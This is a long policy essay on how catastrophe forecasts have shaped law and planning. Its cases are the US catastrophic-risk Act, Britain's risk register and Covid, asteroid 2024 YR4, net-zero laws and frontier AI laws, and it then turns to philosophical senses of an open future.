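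The Act counts only human extinction as an existential risk, so a permanent world tyranny would not qualify. It defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without specifying a death toll. Congress asked for expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. It also asked for estimates for each of the main threats "where reasonably feasible and credible", a list of threats that included very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the danger would grow or shrink over ten years.

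Congress meant the assessment to lead to preparation. The Secretary must add an annex to each of the federal government's emergency plans, setting out how it would meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that power, transport, communications, health care, water and other infrastructure have failed at several levels, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

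The Act sets no deadline for the annex, and the later deadlines run from it, so an administration can put off the exercise indefinitely without missing a deadline by never writing the annex. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary's only new authority is to coordinate the assessments and reports. The original bill, as described in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, would also have had an interagency committee report on whether the government's plans for keeping itself running were adequate for each risk.

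The Department of Homeland Security gave the assessment to a research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for it. RAND announced the result in a newsletter of 31 October, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), ten months after the report was due to Congress. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably keep rising for the next ten years. It attributed the increase to human activity and found that the natural dangers were steady or falling.

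They could estimate likelihood more precisely for some hazards than for others. They estimated that supereruptions occur about every 15,000 years, close to the 17,000 years of Rougier and colleagues, and that asteroids about three kilometres wide hit Earth about every ten million years. They put the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1 percent. For nuclear war, they could only report that published estimates of its probability this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent, and they gave no number for AI.

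Willis and colleagues did not base the assessment on probabilities, although the Act seems to call for them. They considered the evidence too thin for several of the hazards, and doubted that structured elicitation of experts would fix this where a risk is very new or poorly understood. They also thought that putting six such different processes on one scale would hide more than it showed, and their table of findings has no combined figure. Instead, they asked the same questions about each disaster: how it might unfold, what effects it would have, what could interrupt it and how good the evidence is.

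Leaving out an overall number was scientifically defensible, but it made the assessment less useful for influencing policy, because Congress has no overall figure to compare with the next report's. The approach does separate hazards that governments can plan for from those they first need to study. The team recommended plans where the evidence is adequate and federal research where it isn't. They knew of no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, though they did find proposals to contain the erupted material with "stratospheric tents or sky bots". They marked response and recovery "not applicable" for AI, because it is too uncertain how a disaster would unfold and what it would lead to.

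The assessment could also lower concern about a risk. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, pointed out that the RAND team did not identify climate change as an existential risk. The team judged that 2°C of warming would be catastrophic locally and regionally but not globally.

Since then the federal government has changed direction. On the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for the dissolution of FEMA in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). In March 2025 he signed an order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, that created a National Risk Register. The register will measure risks to national infrastructure, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The order also gave officials 240 days to review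 national preparedness policies and recommend how to move away from an "all-hazards" approach, which the RAND team had favoured. That approach means preparing for consequences that many disasters share, such as hunger or loss of power, whatever the cause.

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (June 2026) calls for "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". It mentions neither the 2022 Act nor the RAND assessment. Of the six hazards RAND assessed, it names only artificial intelligence, which it presents as an American asset. The administration argues that disasters cost federal taxpayers more and more, and that money spent on remote dangers isn't available for likely ones. But Congress had asked specifically about threats of very low likelihood, and most of RAND's hazards are a concern only because of unlikely scenarios.

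The Act has produced one published assessment, which was late, and the strategy that governs American resilience does not use it. The next report is due in December 2033. According to Legis1, a legislative news service, the results of national exercises are not public, so the public may learn little from the FEMA exercise if it does take place.

### A planning register: Britain and influenza

The British government scores its risks every few years in a confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an external version, currently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). Each risk, such as flooding or a pandemic, belongs to a department, which assesses how likely it is and how bad it would be.

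Departments score one version of each danger, called the reasonable worst-case scenario. According to a method document in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this stops officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The scenario has to be "challenging yet plausible". Under an earlier method, described in chapter 3 of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, officials first discarded highly implausible scenarios and then chose a demanding one from the rest.

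Likelihood is the chance that a scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period, and impact is a combined score across seven kinds of harm (Cabinet Office, *Risk assessments*). Both are plotted on a five-by-five grid. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic the top score for impact and the second-highest for likelihood, a 5 to 25 percent chance over five years, or about 1 to 5.6 percent a year. This wide range refers to a pandemic as severe as the one in the scenario, and a milder one is more likely.

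Before Covid-19, the register had two entries for infectious disease. In the 2017 edition, pandemic influenza might make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while an "emerging infectious disease" might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. The estimates differed because influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, whereas the SARS coronavirus of 2003 had infected about 8,000 people worldwide before health authorities stopped it. Officials expected another new virus to behave as SARS had. The national pandemic strategy they wrote in 2011 was for influenza.

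Covid-19 came from the family of viruses in the register's small entry but reached the scale of the large one. More than 235,000 people in the UK had died with it by the end of 2023, well within the register's range for influenza. The register's forecast of size was therefore fairly good, but it misled planners about the kind of disease. The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. Britain had a stockpile of influenza drugs, which were useless against a coronavirus, and no system for testing and tracing contacts on a large scale.

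The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), on 18 July 2024, after taking more than 200 witness statements and hearing 68 witnesses (NHS Providers, 2024). The report concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised officials for relying on a single scenario, for planning to deal with the effects of a disease rather than to prevent its spread, and for paying too little attention to the people whom a pandemic would hurt most. It also found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific advice and did not question it enough. The Inquiry thought that better preparation might have reduced the deaths and the economic damage, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*.

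The single scenario began as a way to make scores comparable, and it does that tolerably well. But planners went wrong when they treated it as a prediction and built a strategy around influenza alone. A range of scenarios would have shown which measures were useful against several diseases and which were useful only against influenza.

The government hadn't fully prepared even for influenza, so a better scenario would not have been enough. In 2016 its three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic, Exercise Cygnus, showed that British plans could not cope with one. By June 2020 officials had completed eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. They had moved staff to planning for a no-deal departure from the European Union, which had a fixed deadline.

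The register has little legal force of its own. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires emergency services, councils and health bodies to assess the risks in their areas and keep plans, and they use the national scores to do so. But no score requires a minister to buy anything. According to a summary by REHIS, the Scottish environmental health institute, the Inquiry recommended a simpler system, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness. The Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, gave the UK's four governments six months to reply, and the British government ran a large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025.

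Officials have also revised the register. Since the 2025 edition, which had 89 risks, departments have been able to update a risk whenever the evidence changes, according to the BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). The pandemic entry now includes an unknown "disease X", but it still assumes that up to half the population will have symptoms, as the old influenza scenario did.

### A trigger: asteroid 2024 YR4

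On 27 December 2024 a survey telescope in Chile found an asteroid that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. It posed no threat to humanity as a whole, but it set off the same procedure that a larger asteroid would.

That procedure depends on two groups that space agencies and observatories set up under United Nations auspices in 2014. The International Asteroid Warning Network finds and tracks objects. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, made up of space agencies, considers how to deflect them. They had agreed in advance what each level of risk would require:

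- If an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth, the network issues a warning.
- If the object is larger than 50 metres, has more than a 1 percent chance of impact and could arrive within 50 years, the space agencies start to plan possible missions.
- If an object larger than 20 metres has more than a 10 percent chance of impact within 20 years, governments should start to prepare on the ground.

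The estimate for 2024 YR4 passed 1 percent on 27 January 2025. Two days later the network issued its notice, the first for a real asteroid, and the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs passed it to member states. The space agencies met in Vienna in early February and thought it too soon to recommend a mission. Observatories kept measuring, and astronomers obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope to better estimate the asteroid's size.

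NASA's estimate of the impact probability reached 3.1 percent on 18 February, the highest ever for an asteroid of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5 percent the next day and to 0.004 percent by 24 February.

That rise and fall looks like a mistake followed by a correction, but astronomers had expected something like it. In a simplified version of the calculation, the asteroid will cross the Earth's neighbourhood somewhere on a line of length *L*, and every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so as long as it lies on the line the chance of impact is

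*p* = 12,700 km / *L*.

When the line of the asteroid's possible positions is 1.27 million kilometres long and includes the Earth, the chance of impact is 1 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and it still includes the Earth, the chance rises to 3.1 percent, even though nothing in them points to the Earth in particular. A few more observations usually shorten the line until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing. The figure of 3.1 percent was right for the evidence of 18 February, and it meant that the asteroid had a 31 in 32 chance of missing.

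The trigger worked because it required a response proportionate to a weak forecast. At 1 percent, the network had to tell people and keep looking, which took little effort and improved the forecast. The threshold for the more demanding step, preparing on the ground, was 10 percent, and the estimate never came near it. The swine flu officials of 1976 had no similar set of thresholds for increasing their response in stages.

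None of this was legally binding. If the estimate had kept rising, no rule would have required any country to build or pay for a spacecraft, and the space agencies could only have advised. The arrangement has shown that a warning will reach governments, but whether they would act on it together has not yet been tested.

### A target: from the 1.5°C report to net-zero laws

In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. They invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, to report on the lower limit. The IPCC published *Global Warming of 1.5°C* in October 2018. In the modelled pathways that kept to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, worldwide carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero, where people remove as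 much from the air as they add, around 2050. Emissions reached net zero around 2070 in the pathways for 2°C.

These conditional forecasts give the emissions that would go with each temperature, and governments decide which temperature to aim for. The finding also concerned global carbon dioxide emissions, so a country that wanted a law still had to decide its own share of the effort and whether to include other greenhouse gases such as methane.

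Britain acted on the report quickly. A week after it was published, ministers asked the Climate Change Committee, their statutory adviser, whether the national target should change. The committee replied in May 2019 that the UK should reach net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2050, partly because a rich country with a long history of emissions ought to do more than the average. In June Parliament amended the Climate Change Act 2008 to raise the required cut from 80 percent of 1990 levels to 100 percent. New Zealand passed a net-zero law that November, but excluded methane from farm animals and waste, which got a separate target. The European Union made climate neutrality by 2050 binding in 2021. By then 2050 had become a deadline in public argument, which dismayed critics who think such dates displace political choice.

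The British law requires the Secretary of State to meet the 2050 target and to keep within a series of five-year limits, called carbon budgets, on the way there. Campaigners have used this duty in court. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net-zero strategy was unlawful because it did not properly show how its policies would meet the budgets, and in May 2024 it ruled against the replacement plan as well. The judges could make ministers produce a plan that showed how they would meet the budgets, but could not order a particular measure, such as closing a power station.

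A legal target lasts as long as a majority supports it. British emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level, and the 2050 target, which a Conservative government introduced, remains law. But in October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. In the same month, New Zealand's government announced that it would lower its 2050 methane target from a 24–47 percent cut to a 14–24 percent cut. The European Union agreed in December 2025 to cut emissions by 90 percent by 2040, but allowed countries to meet up to five percentage points of that with foreign carbon credits. The United States, which never had a national net-zero law, left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

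Worldwide emissions have not followed the IPCC's pathway. They were higher in 2024 than in 2010, and the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimates that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century. National laws have required some governments to produce plans and budgets, but nobody is responsible for the global total, which is what the IPCC's forecast was about.

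### A legal definition: catastrophe in AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

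The legal threshold of fifty people harmed is very low by the standards of this field. Bostrom and Ćirković's example of a clearly global catastrophe, ten million deaths, is 200,000 times as large. Legislators had a practical reason to set the threshold low. A company can investigate an incident that harms fifty people and a court can rule on it, but a law that covered only global catastrophes could not be applied until it was too late. As a result, "catastrophic" now has a legal meaning that has little to do with its meaning in the forecasts.

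California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever the probability of such an incident, and places the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and address catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

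Legislators chose computation and revenue because they are easier to measure than risk, but both are only proxies for it. A company could train a dangerous model with less computation, and most models above the computation cutoff may never hurt anyone. Under the framework, a company also sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The state can penalise the company for breaking them, but the company can change them if it publishes the change and its reasons.

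New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a higher threshold for harm, set at 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion of damage. That version would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the Act close to California's law, which has no such ban. New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

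The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers "systemic risk", the widespread harm that the most capable general-purpose models could do to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

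These laws bind companies more firmly than the American Act of 2022 binds the government. But they mostly require companies to make and publish risk assessments, and to take some precautions of their own design. California's law requires developers to describe the danger but sets no limit on how much is acceptable.

### What made the difference

| Case | Who had to act | What set off the duty | Money | Who could enforce it |
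|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2022 | Secretary of Homeland Security, with FEMA | Dates for reports, none for the annex | None in the Act | Congress, by asking |
| UK risk register | Departments to score, mostly local bodies to plan | No score requires action | Ordinary budgets | Nobody in particular |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Warning network and space agencies | 1 percent chance of impact, plus size | Existing observatories | Nobody |
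| UK net-zero law | Secretary of State | 2050 and five-year budgets | Decided by each government | Courts |
| AI laws | Large developers | Computation, and in California revenue | Companies pay | Attorneys general, European Commission |

Under the British climate law and the AI laws, a court or regulator could act against those who didn't comply. The asteroid procedure was not legally binding, but everyone followed it. The American assessment and the British register mainly provided information.

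Naming a duty-holder is plainly not enough, since the 2022 Act names two. Congress also gave NASA a clear duty in 2005, to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. But for years Congress did not fund the space telescope NASA needed, and by the deadline astronomers had found fewer than half of them. NASA now plans to launch the telescope no earlier than 2027.

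Money alone would not have saved the British pandemic plan either, because officials would probably have spent much of it on influenza drugs. The asteroid network had a fixed trigger, people already employed to respond to it, and a first step that required so little that nobody had a reason to refuse. It's hard to transfer all of that to other dangers. Astronomers can compute a probability of impact that their colleagues will accept, but if the trigger were a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe, people would argue about whether the risk had reached 1 percent.

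The climate law managed without such an agreed probability because Parliament fixed a quantity that officials can measure. The law also let outsiders go to court when the plan was inadequate. Something similar might have helped the American annex, which has no date and which no one outside government has an obvious way to demand.

### Did the forecasts cause the laws?

Many laws that follow a forecast also follow an incident, so the forecast may not be why they passed. Congress passed the 2022 Act in the third year of Covid-19. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, its sponsor, Senator Gary Peters, argued without relying on a probability that such threats were unlikely but hard to foresee, and that the country should be ready for them. His argument supports preparing even without a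 good forecast, and arguably because there isn't one.

The asteroid procedure has a mixed history too. A UN team had been working on asteroid risk since 2001. In February 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured some 1,500 people, and that December the UN General Assembly welcomed the plan for the two groups. The explosion probably sped up the plan's approval, but the astronomers had already drawn it up.

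The British net-zero law offers unusually good evidence because the same committee gave advice before and after the forecast. In 2016 the Climate Change Committee recommended against setting a new target for the time being. In 2019, after the IPCC's report, it recommended net zero by 2050. But a minister had already told Parliament in March 2016 that the government would need to put the Paris goal of net zero into law, and the only question was how. Sweden had adopted a net-zero target for 2045 in 2017, more than a year before the report. School strikes and the Extinction Rebellion protests of April 2019 also put pressure on Parliament just before it voted. The report seems to have given governments that had already accepted the aim a date and a respectable reason for urgency.

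California, New York and the European Union all passed AI laws in anticipation of disasters larger than any that an AI system was known to have caused, but none of the laws contains an estimate of how likely such a disaster is. The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 may have influenced lawmakers more than any probability did. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, and the state's law, SB 53, followed much of it.

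## What does it mean for the future to be open?

Recent climate and AI laws bind people who had no part in writing them, and the British net-zero target will bind some who are not yet born. Whether such laws make the future less open depends on what "open" means. Philosophers, economists and sociologists use the word in at least four senses: humanity survives with its options intact, a decision-maker can still wait before taking an irreversible step, nobody can yet know what will happen, or people can still choose politically between different courses.

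### Surviving with options intact

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom argued that people do not yet know what the best future for humanity would be. Earlier generations accepted slavery, and the present one may be making mistakes just as serious. He concluded that there is great value in keeping humanity's options open, which means preserving its ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Extinction would end that ability, and so would a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

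Ord's *The Precipice* turns this thought into a three-phase plan, which the online essay *What is existential security?* quotes. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. People should then work out what kind of future would be best, in a "long reflection", and try to achieve it only after that.

Keeping the risk low enough is hard. With a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 100,000. The risk therefore has to keep falling. If it were one in six this century and halved every century after that, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 70 percent. The protections would have to outlast every government that sets them up, and protections that durable may be impossible to change.

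Philosophers use the term "lock-in" for the danger that values, institutions or a distribution of power become so stable that later generations cannot alter them. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, criticise Bostrom's "maxipok" principle on these grounds. Under this principle, people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The summary, *Against Maxipok*, argues that lock-in could happen within the coming century, and that people can influence whether it happens, when, and what becomes permanent. For example, a world constitution that gave a few countries a lasting advantage might not count as an existential catastrophe, but could still make the future much worse than it needed to be.

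Lock-in is also a problem for Ord's sequence. If safety required permanent inspection of every biological laboratory, governments would have to build the inspectorate before anyone had finished reflecting on what it should protect. A defender of the sequence can reply that an inspectorate, unlike extinction, can be reversed. That is true as long as neither the inspectorate nor whoever controls it becomes strong enough to prevent its abolition.

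### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Economists arrived at a similar idea by studying much smaller decisions, such as whether to develop a wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour an irreversible project too strongly when its outcome is uncertain, because it leaves out what the planner might learn by waiting. Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action.

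Suppose a dam is equally likely to bring a net gain of $100 million or a net loss of $60 million, depending on whether the valley it floods contains something valuable that nobody has yet found. Building now is worth $20 million on average. Waiting ten years reduces the possible gain to $80 million and the possible loss to $48 million, but gives biologists time to survey the valley.

- If the planner waits and learns nothing, the dam is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 48 = $16 million.
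- If the planner waits for the survey and builds only if the valley turns out to be ordinary, the choice is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = $40 million.

Building at once is worth $20 million on average. A planner who forgets about the survey values waiting at only $16 million and builds, while one who remembers it values waiting at $40 million and waits. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, 40 − 16 = $24 million. This doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since both planners want the best average result.

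Quasi-option value can support either restricting dangerous technologies early or waiting. Extinction is irreversible, which seems to favour early restrictions. But the OECD points out that policy costs may also be impossible to recover, and gives fishing fleets as an example of an investment with only one use. A government that spends heavily on a defence against the wrong danger doesn't get the money back, which is a reason to wait before spending. Quasi-option value doesn't determine which irreversible loss matters more.

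The argument also assumes that we learn something by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that in Arrow and Fisher's model the information arrives with time, whatever the planner decides. But some information arrives only if people act. Engineers learn how a new kind of reactor behaves partly by building a small one, and in such cases a limited trial may be worth more than a delay. We learn very little about extinction risk just by waiting, because years without a catastrophe are such weak evidence. A pause in a line of research is therefore most useful if scientists spend it studying the danger.

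A planner may need to learn about values as well as facts. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies option value to uncertainty about what people will want in future. The paper finds that this uncertainty creates a strong motive for conservation, equivalent under certain conditions to a lower discount rate, the rate at which planners mark down later benefits. A generation that doesn't know what its descendants will care about therefore has a reason to leave them more than it would choose for itself, which is close to Bostrom's position.

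### A future that nobody can know yet

Sociologists of time use "open" to describe how modern people experience the future, whether or not a government protects its openness. Esposito (2024), in *Can we use the open future?*, follows the historian Reinhart Koselleck in dating this experience to the later eighteenth century, when people stopped expecting the future to resemble the past and came to see it as something their own decisions would help produce. Nobody could know it in advance, since it did not yet exist. In *Open Future*, she calls this openness "a promise and a threat".

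Her main source is the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In "The Future Cannot Begin" (1976), he distinguished the *present future*, the picture of the future people have now, from *future presents*, the situations they will actually find themselves in. For example, a forecaster can give an event a 37 percent probability today, but by the forecast date it will either have happened or not. Luhmann called a present future open if it "leaves room for several mutually incompatible future presents". Openness is then a matter of degree. People "defuturize" when they allow for fewer and less varied possibilities, and Luhmann counted statistics among the techniques for doing so.

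In the present future of Britain's pandemic planners, for example, the large outbreak was influenza, but the future present of 2020 contained a coronavirus. States have planned in this way for decades. *Governing Futures*, a chapter on how governments manage expectations, describes predictive techniques as a way to reduce potentially chaotic social futures to a few manageable ones, and traces their modern form to Cold War military planning.

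Esposito asks whether anyone can act on an open future without closing it. Planning also creates uncertainty, because other people react to the plan. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bankers used models that covered many scenarios but could not cover the future that resulted from using them. She compares two responses to this problem. In "future-making", people imagine a future that may be improbable and try to bring it about. In "preparedness", they rehearse disasters to get better at handling surprises, assuming the real disaster will differ from the exercise.

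Her own proposal combines the two and draws on studies of innovative organisations. Such an organisation keeps rival standards of success, tolerates more than one way of doing a job, and treats its forecasts as provisional. It can then correct itself when its forecasts prove wrong and take up opportunities nobody foresaw.

This is a sensible answer for a company or a health service, but much of its supporting research comes from finance and business, where a trader who overlooks something loses money and can do better next time. Esposito's approach relies on people surviving to learn in future presents, so it can't replace prevention where the danger is extinction. It also has a drawback in ordinary life, because pensions, contracts and constitutional rights are useful for ruling some futures out. Luhmann's advice, in Esposito's account, is therefore to defuturize as little as possible rather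 than not at all.

### Choosing between futures

A future may be physically possible and imaginable without ever becoming a serious political option. Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, addresses this problem in *"Opening up" and "closing down"* (2008). He separates appraisal, in which people gather knowledge about a choice, from commitment, in which an institution makes it. *Empowering Designs* (Stirling, Leach and colleagues, 2007) describes how appraisal can restrict commitment before any minister has decided. Appraisers close down a choice when they reduce many defensible options to one recommendation without exploring the assumptions behind it, and open it up when they show which options look best under which assumptions.

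Both experts and citizens can open up or close down a decision. A risk analyst can publish results under several sets of assumptions, and a panel of ordinary people can produce a single verdict that hides its members' disagreements. Closing down has practical uses, since a minister has to decide something, and Stirling and colleagues accept that a single recommendation gives her a clear justification. Stirling (2014) later argues that concentrated power also restricts how people can imagine a technology's weaknesses.

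In *The Future as Cultural Fact* (2013), the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai contrasts an "ethics of probability" with an "ethics of possibility". Reddy (2016), in *Savage Minds welcomes guest blogger Deepa S. Reddy*, summarises the first as counting, accounting and measured approaches to risk. The second covers ways of thinking and acting that "increase the horizons of hope" and spread what Appadurai calls the capacity to aspire. In *The Anthropology of the Future*, a review of the book, Canavan (2013) explains this as the capacity to plan, hope and pursue valued goals. Canavan adds that someone who thinks only in probabilities sees the future as "a neurotic insurance agent" would, as a place where things go wrong.

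The contrast is too sharp if it suggests that calculation is incompatible with hope. Appadurai worked with housing activists in Mumbai who did their own counts of slum residents so that the city could not deny that the residents were there. He also argues that research should be a human right. His complaint makes most sense as one about who does the counting and what they count. A survey of 33 global risks records what influential people fear, but it has no questions about what anyone hopes for.

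### When one policy does both

Solar geoengineering shows that a policy can keep the future open in some of these senses but not in others. One proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth, as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did for a year or two. If warming ever threatened worldwide collapse, this might help humanity survive. It might also give people more time to learn about the climate and cut emissions, which is the course the economists' argument supports.

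However, the particles fall out of the air within a few years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a large programme stopped suddenly after decades of rising emissions, most of the warming it had masked would arrive quickly. Later generations would therefore have to choose between continuing the programme and phasing it out slowly. Countries that wanted different global temperatures also could not all get their way. The side effects might be hard to foresee, which would make the future more open in the sociologists' sense, but few people would want that kind of openness.

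### A hundred futures

Arithmetic can show what is at stake in such trade-offs. Take the earlier example of a catastrophe with a 10 percent risk if the government does nothing and a 1 percent risk if it acts. Suppose that 100 futures are open to the society, that all are equally valuable, and that the catastrophe would destroy them all. Doing nothing preserves 90 futures in expectation. Acting saves more of them from the catastrophe, but suppose the policy permanently rules out *k* futures itself. It then preserves

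0.99 × (100 − *k*).

If the policy rules out nine futures, it preserves 90.09, slightly more than inaction. If it rules out ten, it preserves 89.1, and the society would have kept more of its future by taking the risk. In general, a policy that lowers the risk from *r* to *s* preserves more only if the share of futures it rules out is smaller than

(*r* − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

A smaller danger justifies closing off fewer futures to prevent it. A policy that eliminated the risk of extinction but ruled out three futures in a hundred would be worthwhile if that risk were 6 percent, the median estimate of the tournament's experts, but harmful if it were 1 percent, the superforecasters' median. Because *k* counts only permanent losses, a ban that actually ends after twenty years may rule out very little.

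No government could do this sum, because there is no standard unit for counting futures. "A world with nuclear power" could count as one future or fifty, depending on whether the analyst distinguishes types of reactor. An analyst who split the futures that a policy would allow into many versions, and lumped together those it would forbid, could make almost any policy pass. Under Luhmann's definition, the futures must differ greatly from each other, but somebody has to decide which differences are great enough. The sum can also include only futures that people have thought of.

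The assumption that all futures are equally valuable is even less realistic. Suppose that ten of the hundred futures are excellent and the rest are nearly worthless. Inaction preserves nine excellent futures in expectation. A policy that rules out nine of the worthless futures preserves 9.9 excellent ones, while a policy that rules out nine of the excellent futures preserves about one, although *k* is the same in both cases. MacAskill and Assadi argue that an exclusive focus on existential risk would be justified if the likely futures were all either extremely good or close to worthless, but they do not think the future is like that.

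People also want to close some futures. Laws against slavery and child labour reduce the range of possible societies, and few would call that a loss. The number of futures a policy rules out is therefore meaningful only alongside a value judgement about which futures are worth keeping, and for whom. A more accurate estimate of the probability of catastrophe doesn't settle that judgement.

### Signs that a future is narrowing

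Outsiders can still watch for narrowing without counting anything, by checking which options an official study includes. Stirling and colleagues describe cost-benefit analyses of large dams that included no other ways to supply water or power and gave little or no weight to livelihoods with no market price. Lorenz Keyßer and Manfred Lenzen pointed out in 2021 that the scenarios in the IPCC's report on 1.5°C all assumed continued economic growth, so governments could not use them to see how a shrinking economy would affect the target. Some options are left out because they are physically impossible or hard to model, but an omission deserves attention when informed people defend the option and the study gives no reason for leaving it out.

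A second sign is that officials treat a position as irresponsible instead of answering it. In 2001 several organisations held a citizens' jury in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose government planned to move farming towards large-scale commerce and genetically modified crops. Most of the 19 jurors were women, and most came from Dalit and Adivasi communities, which are among India's poorest. They watched films of several possible futures for farming, questioned witnesses, including some from the state government and the seed company Monsanto, and rejected the plan. Officials in India and Britain condemned the jury as rigged, and critics called on the organisers to withdraw their report.

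Stirling and colleagues describe this as a closed debate forced open, but some of them were involved in it, so they are not neutral. The critics could fairly say that the jury did not speak for the whole state, because the organisers had deliberately chosen jurors from marginalised groups, largely in areas where their partner organisations worked. But that was a poor reason to demand that the report disappear, since the state government's own plan had left these farmers out.

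Officials can also dismiss the forecasters in this way. The White House's 2026 resilience strategy set some scenarios aside as "fantastical" instead of giving an estimate. Some positions deserve dismissal, such as claims that the evidence plainly contradicts. But a refusal to discuss disagreements about how much risk to accept, or who should bear it, is a warning sign.

Irreversible commitments are the easiest sign to check, because an observer can ask how long it would take to undo a decision, what that would cost, and who has the authority. Britain's net-zero target is fairly easy to reverse, since Parliament can repeal it by a simple majority, though power stations and cables built to meet it will last for decades. Nuclear waste is a harder case. A sealed repository protects future people who may have no working government, while an accessible store leaves them free to choose another solution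 but needs guards for as long as the waste stays there. Parotte, Macq and Delvenne compared waste policy in France and Canada and found that public and expert knowledge shaped the commitments in different ways at different stages, which led to lopsided trade-offs. French law requires any deep repository to remain reversible for at least a hundred years, but the waste will be dangerous for far longer.

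## Do forecasts discipline the people they are meant to protect?

A forecast could also narrow the future without any law or irreversible commitment, if people came to live by it. Followers of the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) argue that this happens in four steps. A forecast turns an event that hasn't happened into something officials can describe, measure and compare. That knowledge lets them define some conduct as safe and some as unsafe. Schools, employers and public agencies then teach the safe conduct and check that people follow it. Eventually people check their own conduct without needing to be forced.

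In the 1950s, American civil defence planners estimated what a Soviet nuclear attack would do to large cities and how many more people would live if they took cover. Schools drilled children to crouch under their desks, and once a year from 1954 an exercise called Operation Alert cleared the streets of dozens of cities. In New York, it was illegal to refuse to take shelter.

### Plague and smallpox

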